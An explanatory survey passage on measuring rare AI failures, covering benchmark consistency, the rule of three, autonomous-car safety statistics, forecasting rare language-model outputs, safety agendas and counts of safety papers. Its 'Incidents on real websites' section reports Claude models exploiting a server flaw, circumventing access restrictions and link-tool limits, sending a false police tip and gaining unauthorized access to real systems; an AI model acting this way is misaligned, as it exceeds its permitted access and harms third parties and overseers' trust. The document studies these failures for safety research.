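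The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. All five could solve every family at least once, but on average they were consistently right on only 85.8% of families (range 80.5% to 92.4%). Across all 18 models, the share of families solved at least once exceeded the share solved consistently by 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and longer reasoning helped much less with perception than with text.

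Some of that drop is simple arithmetic. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get four questions in a row right only about 89% of the time. The drop still matters to users, because an automated process with four such steps would fail about once in nine runs, which is not obvious from a single-try score of 97%.

The questions do not represent ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models had gotten it wrong in four tries and a failure would look absurd to a person. The results show that strong models still make elementary mistakes, but not how often users encounter them. The score also treats every mistake alike, including harmless ones such as miscounting mugs. It measures consistency on easy tasks, which is related to rare failure but different from catastrophic failure.

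### The case for leaderboards

Despite these problems, leaderboards made robustness measurable. Before them, researchers could choose their own corruptions or attacks and report whichever results looked best. Two early competitions for adversarial defenses recorded only the best entries on closing day. One website collected claims of robustness but relied on volunteers to test them, and Croce and colleagues report that volunteers did so too rarely. RobustBench tested every entry itself and soon had more than 120 evaluations.

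In 2021 the leaderboard's top CIFAR-10 model was 66.6% accurate under attack and 92.2% accurate on unaltered images. Four years earlier, Mądry and colleagues had reported 46% accuracy under attack with the same limit on how much each image could be changed, although they used different attacks and the newer model had extra training data. The leaderboard opened only in 2020, so it is hard to say how much of this progress it caused, but it made the progress much easier to verify.

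Koh and colleagues argue that shared datasets speed up research by focusing attention and allowing fair comparisons. Shared datasets also expose methods that don't work. Without WILDS, it would have been easier to believe that group DRO protects against every kind of shift. The relative score in ImageNet-C showed early on that better accuracy was not the same as better robustness.

Some weaknesses of leaderboards are fixable. A benchmark can report performance on the worst group alongside the average, and its makers can keep most of the questions private, as Kelly and colleagues did by releasing only about a fifth of theirs. A public ranking that rewards protection against failures nobody listed is harder to design. Developers can train on any distortion in a published test, so the six distortions in LAION-C will stay unfamiliar to models only as long as developers keep them out of the training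 data.

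## Measurement in use: failures too rare for a test set to show

Keeping a benchmark's questions private stops developers from training on them but does not make the test larger. A failure that happens once in a million uses will almost certainly not appear in a few thousand test cases. Developers have to infer its frequency from tests in which it never occurs, or wait until the system is in use.

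### The rule of three

Suppose a model fails on each use with probability p, independently of every other use. The chance that n tests show no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. At 95% confidence, the largest failure rate that a clean record leaves plausible is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

For small p, log(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ −log(0.05)/n = 2.996/n ≈ 3/n.

Under what statisticians call the rule of three, if a model passes n tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. After 1,000 such tests the bound is 0.3%, so the model could still fail up to 3,000 times in a million uses. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes three million tests without a failure, and the 10⁻⁹ that safety engineers want takes three billion. A similar shortage of data limits conformal prediction with small calibration samples. If one of the n tests fails,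 the bound rises to about 4.7/n.

The bound is an upper limit rather than an estimate, and the true rate may be far lower. The 95% means that a model with a failure rate above the bound would fail at least once in more than 95% of such tests. This holds only if the tests are independent, come from the same source as later uses, and reveal every failure. If the 1,000 tests are ten variants of each of 100 questions, and the model tends to pass or fail all ten together, the bound is closer to 3% than to 0.3%.

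### What engineers knew about flight software

Engineers who build flight software have faced this problem for decades. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA (1993) considered a requirement of at most one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. A program that just meets this requirement fails on average once in 10¹⁰ hours, so testers would need about 1.1 million years to see one copy fail, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

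Several programs can be combined so that the system fails only if they all fail at once, but separately written programs often fail on the same difficult inputs. If two programs each failed once in 10,000 runs and their failures were independent, they would fail together once in 100 million runs. Butler and Finelli pointed out that establishing independence takes about as much testing as measuring the combined system directly, which here means some 300 million runs without a failure. The same problem applies to the extra sensors and safeguards that the National Academies suggest adding to an unreliable classifier. They may make the system much safer, but testing the parts separately doesn't show by how much.

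Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, studied what a clean record implies about the future. Suppose an assessor starts with no opinion about the failure rate, treats every rate as equally likely, and then sees t₀ hours of operation without a failure. The probability of a further t hours without one is

t₀/(t₀ + t).

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing therefore has a 50% chance of running for another 1,000. By the same reasoning, a language model that had answered a million queries without a catastrophe would have only about a 0.1% chance of answering the next billion without one.

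An assessor who has good reasons to expect a low failure rate, such as a proof about the code, can be more confident, but very little of that confidence then comes from the test. Developers of large neural networks have fewer such reasons because they can seldom prove much about how a network will behave.

### Evidence from driving

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the RAND Corporation, applied this arithmetic to autonomous cars, treating each mile as a trial. In 2013, American drivers caused or suffered 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its own rate is no higher, a fleet would have to drive

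n = log(0.05)/log(1 − 1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

without a single death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years.

That is the most favorable case. If the fleet has fatal crashes, estimating its death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles. Showing that its death rate is 20% lower than that of human drivers, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference, would take about 11 billion. Injuries are about 70 times more common than deaths, so showing a 20% lower injury rate would take 161 million miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish safety by test-driving before release, and recommended other kinds of testing, pilot studies, and regulations that change as evidence comes in.

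Waymo, which runs a robotaxi service in several American cities, has since accumulated a comparable distance by carrying passengers. Its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. The company compares their crashes with those of human drivers on surface streets in the same areas. The counts below are calculated from the percentages and differences it publishes.

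| Outcome of crash | Expected at the human rate | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | about 1,024 | about 183 | 82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | about 437 | about 80 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | about 58 | about 3 | 95% |

These differences are far too large to be due to chance. Even for serious crashes, where Waymo's count is only about three, the 95% interval for the underlying average reaches only 8.8, still 85% below the human figure. The reduction in injuries varies by type of crash and was 96% for collisions at intersections but only 48% for front-to-rear collisions.

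The data cannot show whether Waymo's fleet has a lower death rate than human drivers. At the national rate, human drivers would have about three deaths over this distance, so an equally dangerous fleet would have about a 5% chance of having none. Waymo does not publish a separate count of fatal crashes and acknowledges that it has driven too few miles for a statistically significant comparison. The combined category of serious injury or death doesn't show how many people died, because its three crashes could include three deaths or none.

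As a partial substitute, Waymo simulated how its system would have handled fatal crashes that human drivers had in Chandler, Arizona. The system avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is reasonable evidence about familiar causes of death such as speeding and drunkenness, but reconstructions of human crashes cannot include the kinds of crashes that only a machine would cause.

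The comparison also depends on where and when the cars drove. It excludes freeways, and Waymo's cities have little snow. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts have also noted that the fleet drives only on roads mapped in advance. The totals combine many versions of the software, so a serious fault in the newest version might not have had time to show. Waymo uses a separate safety case, a structured argument supported by tests, to decide whether each version is ready, and later uses the crash data to check that process.

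### Forecasting from near misses

A pass-or-fail result discards some information. A language model may refuse a dangerous request in a test and yet comply with the same request once in 10,000 tries. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these small probabilities to predict failures among far more queries than they test. Most of the researchers work at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. With natural logarithms, the method has five steps:

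1. For each of m test queries, estimate the elicitation probability p, which is the chance that a response shows the unwanted behavior. For one exact sentence, this can be read directly from the probabilities the model assigns to words. For a broader behavior, sample many responses and count.
2. Convert each probability into a score, ψ = −log(−log p). A higher probability gives a higher score.
3. Take the ten highest scores. For each one, find S, the share of test queries that score at least as high, and fit a straight line, log S = aψ + b, where a is negative.
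4. Extend the line to the score that only one query in n should reach. There S = 1/n, so −log n = aψ + b, and therefore ψ = −(log n + b)/a.
5. Convert that score back into a probability, exp(−exp(−ψ)). This is the forecast for the most dangerous of n queries.

The formula in the paper's fourth step has log n − b, but the fitted line gives log n + b. If the line fitted to 1,000 queries has a = −5 and b = −18, the correct formula gives an elicitation probability of about 0.01% for the worst of 1,000 queries, 2.6% for the worst of 100,000, and about 10% for the worst of a million. With the printed sign, the forecast for the worst of the original 1,000 would be over 99%, which contradicts the data used to fit the line.

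The straight line comes from extreme value theory, which Pasche and colleagues also used to extend conformal prediction. The largest values in big samples tend to follow one of three distributions. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel distribution, for which log S becomes a straight line at high scores. They argue informally for this choice and then test it.

In their main test, a language model wrote 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances to draw out instructions. The researchers used between 100 and 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. A simpler baseline, which fits a log-normal distribution to all the test queries instead of a line to the top ten, was off by 2.4 orders, or a factor of about 250.

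The new method's forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. If the average error covers the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by more than three orders of magnitude on average. Increasing the number of test queries from 100 to 1,000 reduced the average error by about 0.7 orders of magnitude.

Underestimates are the more dangerous mistake because they make a developer think a model is safer than it is. The new method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the baseline, so developers who use it should still expect some forecasts to be too low.

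The method can also forecast aggregate risk, the chance that at least one of n queries produces the behavior:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

Aggregate risk, the probability that at least one query elicits the failure, can be high even if no single query is very dangerous. With 100,000 queries that each have a 0.003% chance of eliciting the failure, it is about 95%. The average error for aggregate risk was 1.3 orders of magnitude, compared with 2.5 for the baseline.

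Most of these experiments measured the probability of one exact sentence, although a model could give the same instructions in many other words. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled whole responses and counted any that contained a key term. They included only substances for which all queries in a set of 100 had elicitation probabilities below 50%, since a developer would want a forecast in those cases. The average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude. But with 100 to 500 responses per query, the smallest nonzero probability they could record was 0.2%, so this test did not reach the very small probabilities in the main one. They also forecast how often models would choose power-seeking answers to multiple-choice questions under different instructions, with good results, though a model's choice between two written options may not match what it does when it can act freely.

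All the forecasts assume that later queries come from the same distribution as the test queries. Jones and colleagues did not test the forecasts when this assumption fails, and they acknowledge that attackers adapt and users find new applications. Their longest forecasts covered about a thousand times as many queries as they tested, whereas a developer who tests 1,000 queries and then serves a billion has to extrapolate by a factor of a million. Deliberate searches for failures do not need this extrapolation, but they may find failures too rare to matter or miss common ones. The forecasts are meant to inform release decisions, though the paper describes no release that depended on one.

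### Estimating the probability of a single output

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) covers a problem posed by the Alignment Research Center, which is how to estimate the probability of a catastrophic output without first finding an input that causes it. In place of a catastrophe, Wu and Hilton used an outcome they could check exactly, which was whether a small language model's next token (roughly, its next word) would be a particular one. The inputs were random strings from eight artificial sources, such as Python code or Spanish words.

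They ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs to find the true probabilities, then chose target words with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each estimation method could run the model only 65,536 times. If a target word never appeared in that many runs, the rule of three would give an upper bound of about 4.6 × 10⁻⁵ on its probability. That bound is higher than every target's true probability, so ordinary sampling could not tell the targets apart.

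One approach, importance sampling, draws inputs from a distribution q that makes the rare output more common, then corrects for this by multiplying each success by p(x)/q(x), where p is the original distribution. For example, if a certain phrase occurs in one input in a million, the method could put it in one input in a thousand and count each resulting success as a thousandth of a success. The estimate is correct on average, but it is zero whenever none of the sampled inputs produces the output.

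The alternative, activation extrapolation, avoids the search. Wu and Hilton's main version records the model's internal activations on random inputs and splits the activations for each input into two uncorrelated parts. It then combines every first part with every second part, which turns 65,536 real samples into about 4.3 billion synthetic ones. The estimate is the share of synthetic samples that would produce the target word. The method assumes the two parts are independent, but uncorrelated quantities can still be dependent.

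Both approaches did better than ordinary sampling, and importance sampling did best. Wu and Hilton are still interested in extrapolation because training a model to reduce an importance-sampling estimate is much like adversarial training, which works only on failures that a search can find. An estimate that doesn't require an example of the failure could let developers train against failures even when nobody has found an input that causes them.

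Their error measure gives the tail considerable weight. For a true probability p and an estimate q, the loss is

p/q − log(p/q) − 1.

The loss is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high. It depends only on the ratio between the estimate and the true probability, so a tenfold error about a one-in-a-billion event counts as much as one about a one-in-a-hundred-thousand event. Because the loss is infinite for an estimate of zero, Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a developer would not know.

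In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) propose a loss that stays finite at zero and lets the user choose how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate. They also adapt multilevel splitting, which breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. For instance, an event with a probability of 10⁻⁹ can be split into nine steps, each with a probability of one in ten. When errors in both directions counted about equally, their method beat Wu and Hilton's extrapolation on two of three small models and nearly tied on the third. When underestimates counted much more, the extrapolation could win because it tended to overestimate. A developer auditing for catastrophes might reasonably prefer it for that reason.

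This research covers much rarer events than Jones and colleagues did and can check its answers exactly, but it uses models with at most four layers and inputs that no user would write. Jones and colleagues studied commercial models and realistic requests, but had to extrapolate. Both approaches need someone to define the unwanted output in advance.

### Incidents on real websites

Some failures are discovered only when a system does something nobody had thought to test. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) describes Claude models acting on real websites in ways the company had not intended. The models exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms, worked around restrictions on data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on a web tool.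 Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases it had found had minimal real-world impact.

In one test, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On a page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia, the model filled in a police form, saying that it might have seen someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms. The developers had listed the harms they could think of, which did not include sending a false tip.

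The model sent the tip on July 18. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police learned of it only when Anthropic told them on October 7, 81 days later. The police then found that their website had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it. They called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

An earlier investigation also shows how long a failure can go unnoticed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during hacking tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. A first search of about 141,000 transcripts found three of the cases but missed a set of transcripts that included the fourth.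 That case dated from January and came to light in August. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found no other cases as severe.

These counts do not give a general failure rate. Three cases in 141,000 transcripts is about one in 47,000, while four in 481 million is about one in 120 million. The second figure is lower mainly because most of the transcripts came from other kinds of work, in which the model had no comparable opportunity to fail. The counts also include only the failures that the searches caught. If a monitor detects a fraction s of failures, n uses without a detected failure give an upper bound on the failure rate of about 3/(sn) instead of 3/n, so the bound is ten times higher if the monitor misses nine failures in ten. If the monitor cannot recognize a kind of failure, s is zero and a clean record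 gives no bound on how often that failure occurs.

In response to the incidents, Anthropic changed its training to make such behavior less likely and turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches these actions. These failures were mild enough to learn from afterward, which would not be true of a catastrophe.

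## Documents: black swans in machine learning safety agendas

Safety researchers write agendas partly to prepare for failures that have not happened yet. An agenda lists the problems its authors think others should work on, so it is evidence of which failures they had in mind and how severe a harm they were willing to name.

### Cleaning robots and power grids

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, described five problems that could lead to accidents, meaning harmful behavior that a system's designers did not intend. They set aside extreme scenarios, such as a superintelligent system with the wrong objective, because they thought these led to imprecise speculation. Most of their examples involve a fictional office-cleaning robot that knocks over a vase, puts a wet mop in an electrical outlet or washes a pet with soap. A more serious example is an agent that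 overloads a power grid because it wrongly believes a region needs more electricity. They called small accidents "a very concrete threat" and found the risk of larger ones harder to gauge.

The agenda covers rare catastrophes. It discusses worst-case and risk-sensitive objectives for reinforcement learning, and notes that nobody had yet tested these with deep neural networks. It also points out that engineers can program a robot helicopter to climb whenever it gets too close to the ground, but they can't write a rule for everything that could go wrong on a power grid.

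One alternative is to penalize an agent for having any large effect on the world, so that nobody has to list everything it shouldn't damage. Amodei and colleagues found problems with the obvious ways to do this. An agent that loses points for every change to its surroundings will try to stop people from changing them. Another option is to penalize "empowerment", which measures how precisely an agent can control its future surroundings. But an agent with a button that cuts off power to a million homes has only one bit of empowerment, despite the size of the effect, because it can only press the button or leave it alone.

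*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* recommended testing agents in a broad set of simulated environments with very different pitfalls, because an agent trained on one kind of catastrophe may learn to avoid only that kind. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) later compared three of the five problems with real cases to find difficulties that the original framework did not adequately address.

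### Stop signs and the Flash Crash

Two of the 2016 authors, John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt, also worked on the 2021 agenda, *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*. In it, Hendrycks and colleagues define safety research as work that makes the adoption of machine learning more beneficial, "with emphasis on long-term and long-tail risks". They cover black swans first.

One of their examples is a stop sign, which may be tilted, partly hidden or displayed on an LED panel. A car should ignore one that is printed on a shirt or that a traffic officer is holding upside down. Another example is the Flash Crash of 2010, when automated trading systems overreacted to unusual market conditions and created a feedback loop that wiped out a trillion dollars of stock value in minutes. They also mention the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people, as a warning about companies that take shortcuts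 on safety to keep up with competitors.

The stop signs are known rare cases, since anyone who can list them can also collect pictures of them. The Flash Crash is closer to a black swan. Its danger came from many systems reacting to one another, so testing a single trading program on past prices might not have revealed it.

Hendrycks and colleagues asked for benchmarks with new, unusual and extreme events, including some that are hard even for people. They also wanted simulations in which random shocks permanently change what happens next, or in which a system's outputs alter its surroundings. They argued that matching human performance would not be enough, because the 2008 financial crisis and COVID-19 showed that people also cope badly with such events. They preferred tests that cause large drops in accuracy, which does not account for severity.

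### What the 2021 agenda left unsaid

In a comment for the Alignment Newsletter, Hendrycks later explained that the paper was written for machine learning researchers and avoided the term "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) so as not to alienate them. "To prevent needless dismissiveness", it also left existential risks (those that could destroy humanity or permanently curtail its potential) implicit, hinted at them or used the phrase "permanent catastrophe". Hendrycks connected these risks to black swans because a powerful system that becomes unreliable in a new situation could start pursuing the wrong goal. A follow-up post that Hendrycks co-wrote says that much of the academic audience would not have been open to a full discussion of existential risk.

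These remarks partly support the charge against the field, since people who knew it well expected it to dismiss the worst outcomes. But they are evidence of what the writers expected, not of how readers reacted. The choice was also meant to recruit researchers. Hendrycks wanted more than a third of machine learning researchers to work on safety, and thought interesting problems and prestige would attract them better than philosophical arguments.

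Readers who dismiss existential risk may still care about severe harm. Amodei and colleagues had avoided extreme scenarios for the sake of precision. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, argues that many people dismiss the risk because they find a rogue superintelligence implausible, but this means they doubt only one route to catastrophe. The 2021 agenda was cautiously worded, but in June 2022 Hendrycks and Mazeika published a guide to existential risk for AI researchers that used the term openly. Anyone who judges the agenda by its wording alone will underestimate how severe a failure it was meant to address.

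### The Singapore Consensus

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) came out of a conference with more than 100 participants from 11 countries, including staff of AI companies and government institutes. It describes the main goal of risk assessment as understanding the severity and likelihood of a potential harm. It also calls for risk thresholds that require specific action when crossed. For example, developers might treat a system that gives substantial help with cyberattacks as an unacceptable risk. Its research priorities include assessing the risk of losing control of AI and making society more resilient.

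Unlike an accuracy score, this approach explicitly weighs severity and ties the result to a decision. It is harder to apply to black swans, because nobody can estimate the likelihood of an event they have not thought of.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) devotes a separate section to societal resilience because a growing number of incidents had shown that prevention was not enough. It names pandemic-scale threats and loss of control, and recommends fast, broad screening for unknown risks before a model's release. Resilience is particularly useful against black swans. A city with backup power and spare hospital beds is better prepared for many disasters, including ones nobody predicted. The document also states that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that developers need stronger incentives to use them. If so, some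 of the neglect comes from how companies apply research rather than from what researchers study.

### Whether a benchmark can contain a black swan

Taleb defines a black swan as an event that is unexpected, extreme, and seemingly predictable afterward, once people have found explanations for it. The first condition is a problem for the benchmarks that Hendrycks and colleagues proposed, because anyone who puts an event in a benchmark has foreseen it. The event may still be unlike anything in a model's training data, so a benchmark can test how the model handles unfamiliar events, but only those its designers thought of.

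Hendrycks and colleagues reply that a system becomes more robust as it encounters unusual situations. Practice with varied surprises might teach general skills, such as noticing that something is wrong and acting cautiously. Amodei and colleagues had also suggested training on many kinds of data, an approach one of the researchers had found helpful in speech recognition.

In image research, robustness to artificial corruptions seldom carried over to natural shifts, and defenses against small perturbations did not carry over to other attacks. These results give reasons to doubt that training on some kinds of shock prepares a system for others. Researchers can test this by training a system on several kinds of shock and then exposing it to a very different kind. Success would be encouraging, although the final test would still be one that someone had thought of.

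In *Position: AI Safety Must Embrace an Antifragile Perspective*, Jin and Lee (2025) accept that many black swans become merely rare events once people partly understand them. They aim to reduce the number of events that remain unknown or underestimated. A benchmark can help with this even if it never contains a true black swan.

### A formal model of misjudged risk

People often assume that black swans come from a changing world. Lee, Park and colleagues (2024), in *A Black Swan Hypothesis*, argue that they can also arise in an unchanging one, when people misjudge both how likely an event is and how bad it would be. In their model, a black swan is a state s and an action a that meet two conditions:

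R(s, a) − u(R(s, a)) < −C

0 < P(s, a) < ε, but people think the probability is zero.

R is the true reward, u(R) is the reward as people perceive it, and P is the probability of reaching that state and taking that action. The constant C sets how large the misjudgment must be, and ε sets how rare the event must be.

Suppose a factory will use a machine for two more days. On the first day, running it fast earns $2 but has a 1% chance of breaking it, while running it slowly earns $1 and is safe. On the second day, a working machine earns $2 and a broken one costs $1,000. Running it fast on the first day has an expected value of 2 + 0.99 × 2 − 0.01 × 1,000 = −$6.02, compared with $3 for running it slowly. A manager who believes that the machine can't break, and that a breakdown would cost only $100, values the fast option at $4 and chooses it.

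Lee and colleagues prove that more experience eliminates errors of estimation but not errors of perception, as long as the perception stays equally distorted. Their lower bound on the resulting error in a policy's value is proportional to

((M − m)p − mε)(M − m)C / M²,

where M is the largest possible loss, m is the loss above which people's misjudgment exceeds C, and p is the probability of the least likely black swan. Since p is smaller than ε, the bound can be positive only if M is more than twice m. If people misjudge only losses more than half as large as the worst possible one, the theorem does not guarantee any error. It also requires losses to have an upper limit. And people can be wrong about a policy's value but still choose the best policy.

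Another theorem holds that misperception cannot change the best policy when there are only two states. The factory is a counterexample, because its machine is either working or broken and the manager still makes the wrong choice. Lee and colleagues explain the theorem by noting that people's distorted probabilities stay in the right order. That would be enough if rewards depended only on the state, but in the factory they also depend on the action.

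A theorem about how soon an agent will encounter a black swan assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other in one step, which is rarely true of real systems. The printed formula is also wrong. If each step has a 0.1% chance of a black swan, the formula implies at least a 90% chance of encountering one on the first step. Reaching a 90% chance takes about 2,300 steps.

The psychology is also uncertain. Lee and colleagues expect most people to pay $15 to insure against a 1% chance of losing $1,000. In their model, people would do this only if they overestimated the risk, treating it as more than 1.5%. This can fit the model if people exaggerate a 1% risk but ignore much rarer ones.

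A more basic limitation is that people in the model have the same list of possible states as the real world. Lee and colleagues include states that people have never imagined by giving them a probability of zero, which treats an event nobody thought of as one somebody considered and ruled out. The model can't help anyone discover such an event beforehand, although it can describe it afterward.

### Systems that improve under stress

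Taleb calls something antifragile if it gets better when exposed to shocks, whereas a robust system merely withstands them. Jin (2024), in *Preparing for Black Swans*, defines the idea mathematically using regret, which is the extra loss a system suffers compared with the best sequence of decisions. If V measures how much the environment changes, a system is antifragile when

regret = h(V),

where h is never negative and is strictly concave, so each additional unit of change adds less regret than the one before. For example, if h(V) = √V, four times as much change only doubles the regret.

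This property is weaker than Taleb's. If V can grow without limit, a strictly concave function that is never negative must keep rising. Each additional change adds less regret than the last, but the system's decisions still fall further behind the best possible ones.

Even this weaker property cannot be achieved in some settings. Jin cites a proof that an adversary who controls the changes can force regret over T steps to at least the order of √(T(1 + V)). If the best decision changes every K steps, T is roughly KV, and the bound is about √K × V. Regret then grows in proportion to V, which the definition does not allow. Jin suggests avoiding this result by assuming that changes are smooth or partly predictable, but warns that such assumptions may exclude black swans.

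Jin and Lee instead call a system antifragile if its average regret falls over time. A system that slowly learns a task in a stable world would qualify without ever experiencing a shock. Measuring regret also requires comparing the system with the best policy in the real world, which nobody knows. Jin and Lee allow a comparison with the best model people can build instead, but an event missing from that model would not count.

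They also argue that black swans are inevitable. Their theorem is that one can construct a false perception that makes a catastrophic policy look best in any environment with at least three states and two steps. This does not show that anyone has that perception. The theorem also fails in an environment where every action earns the same reward, because no policy there can be catastrophic. A corollary gives a lower bound on the loss from a misjudged policy. In the factory, this bound equals the manager's average loss of $9.02, but calculating it requires assuming the size of the misjudgment.

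Jin and Lee make the better argument that an event with a 10% chance of happening each year has a 96% chance of happening within 30 years. The same reasoning applies to any risk that stays constant, so it is a reason to reduce the yearly risk as well as to prepare for the event.

Their practical advice does not depend on the theorems. They recommend regular retesting, outside testers and a shared register of failures, and they treat the claim that a system has passed "the" robustness test as a warning sign. They acknowledge that designing antifragile methods remains an open problem. Jin would restrict deliberate stress to failures from which a system can recover, so the approach depends on developers being able to learn about large failures from small ones, and they could not practice for a disaster that has no milder version.

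## Counts: papers, workshops and surveys

Counts of published papers help show whether researchers later worked on the problems the agendas named. Several groups have estimated the share of papers that are about AI safety, and their estimates range from about 2% to more than 8%. The groups searched different collections over different years and defined safety research differently.

### Four counts

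Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used language models to classify 69,290 papers by title and abstract. Ten conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics accepted these papers between 2020 and 2025. Safety papers rose from 34 (0.5%) in 2020 to 1,282 (6.4%) in 2025. Most of the rise came after 2023, when the share was 1.5%. Research on AI ethics stayed between 5% and 7% of papers, and safety overtook it in 2025.

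A similar count covers only ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three of the leading machine learning conferences. Safety's share of their accepted papers rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026, not including NeurIPS 2026. The 2025 share was 6.1%, close to Silva's 6.4%. This agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks, because both counts used DeepSeek models and nearly the same four categories: safety, ethics, reliability and everything else.

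In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences. They kept a paper if it contained at least one of 216 terms associated with safety or ethics and a language model then judged it relevant. That left 6,442 papers, of which 2,874 matched only safety terms, or about 2.8% of the papers they started with.

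The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) counted articles from far beyond conferences. Experts labeled a sample by hand, then ETO wrote simple rules that predicted those labels and trained a classifier on the results. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* estimates that researchers released about 45,000 AI safety articles between 2018 and 2023, about 2% of all AI research. Newer ETO figures show that American authors contributed to 11,829 safety articles from 2019 to 2024, or 21% of the total, which implies about 56,000 worldwide.

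| Count | Papers searched | Robustness of models built for one task | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silva | 69,290 from ten conferences, 2020–2025 | Counted as reliability | 3.1% (6.4% in 2025) |
| ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS only | 55,794, 2019–2026 | Reliability is a separate category | 4.2% (8.3% in 2026) |
| Roytburg and Miller | 102,329 from 12 conferences, 2020–2025 | Counted as safety | 2.8% |
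| ETO | AI articles with English titles and abstracts, 2018–2023 | Counted as safety | About 2% |

ETO has the lowest share despite using one of the broadest definitions, partly because it compares safety articles with all AI research, including much that leading conferences would not publish. Its data also end in 2023, just before the steepest growth.

### Which papers count as safety research

Silva defines safety research as work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against dangers such as misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. Most of the methods relevant to the charge against machine learning fall outside that definition. Silva classifies corruption tests for image classifiers, detectors of unfamiliar inputs and calibrated uncertainty as reliability research. Silva chose the narrow definition because it matches the risks that trigger action under AI companies'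 safety frameworks. The definition also keeps general gains in reliability from being counted as safety progress, which is the concern behind *Safetywashing*.

To measure how much the definition matters, Silva identified 4,317 papers that also appeared in Roytburg and Miller's data. Roytburg and Miller had classified 1,882 of them as safety. Silva's first screening classified only 27.3% of those (about 514) as safety, 31.0% as reliability, 32.1% as general machine learning and 9.6% as ethics.

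Roytburg and Miller's definition follows the broad agenda of *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, so it includes robustness, uncertainty and verification. According to Silva, the papers classified as general machine learning use safety terms in another sense, as in "conservative" reinforcement learning. The two studies' similar totals, 3.1% and 2.8%, therefore come from largely different papers.

None of the four counts isolates research on rare failures. The 63% that Silva moved to reliability and general machine learning may be more relevant to whether researchers study the tail than the 27% that stayed. ETO's broad count of safety research includes explainability and bias, and it could exclude many robustness papers because its guidelines make an article less likely to qualify if its main evidence is a better benchmark score. A paper on group DRO could count as ethics, reliability or general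 machine learning, depending on how its abstract describes the groups.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) came closer in *AI Safety for Everyone* when they sorted papers by the risk they address. In November 2023 they searched two databases of mostly peer-reviewed research and followed citations from 11 influential papers. They screened 2,783 candidates, kept 383 and found eight types of risk. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers. Their influential examples there include ImageNet-C and the softmax baseline of Hendrycks and Gimpel. The smallest group, undesirable behavior, includes theoretical work on agents that tamper with their own rewards and on malevolent superintelligence.

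The review is good evidence that safety research includes a lot of ordinary engineering, but it is less clear how much of the largest group helps with rare cases. The search terms included every word beginning with "robust", and some of the papers found make classifiers resilient to outliers or wrong labels. As in robust statistics, this can mean giving less weight to rare but valid cases.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh also excluded papers that apply to only one field. They kept this rule in a larger study, *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), which gives safe AI for electrical grids as an example of an excluded topic. A power failure is one of the more serious accidents that *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* describes, so these totals omit some of the work closest to real disasters. The larger study covers 1,780 safety papers and 1,770 ethics papers. Much of the safety collection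 came from a chosen list of laboratories and researchers, so the near-equal numbers don't show that the fields are equally large.

### Why two counts disagree about the early years

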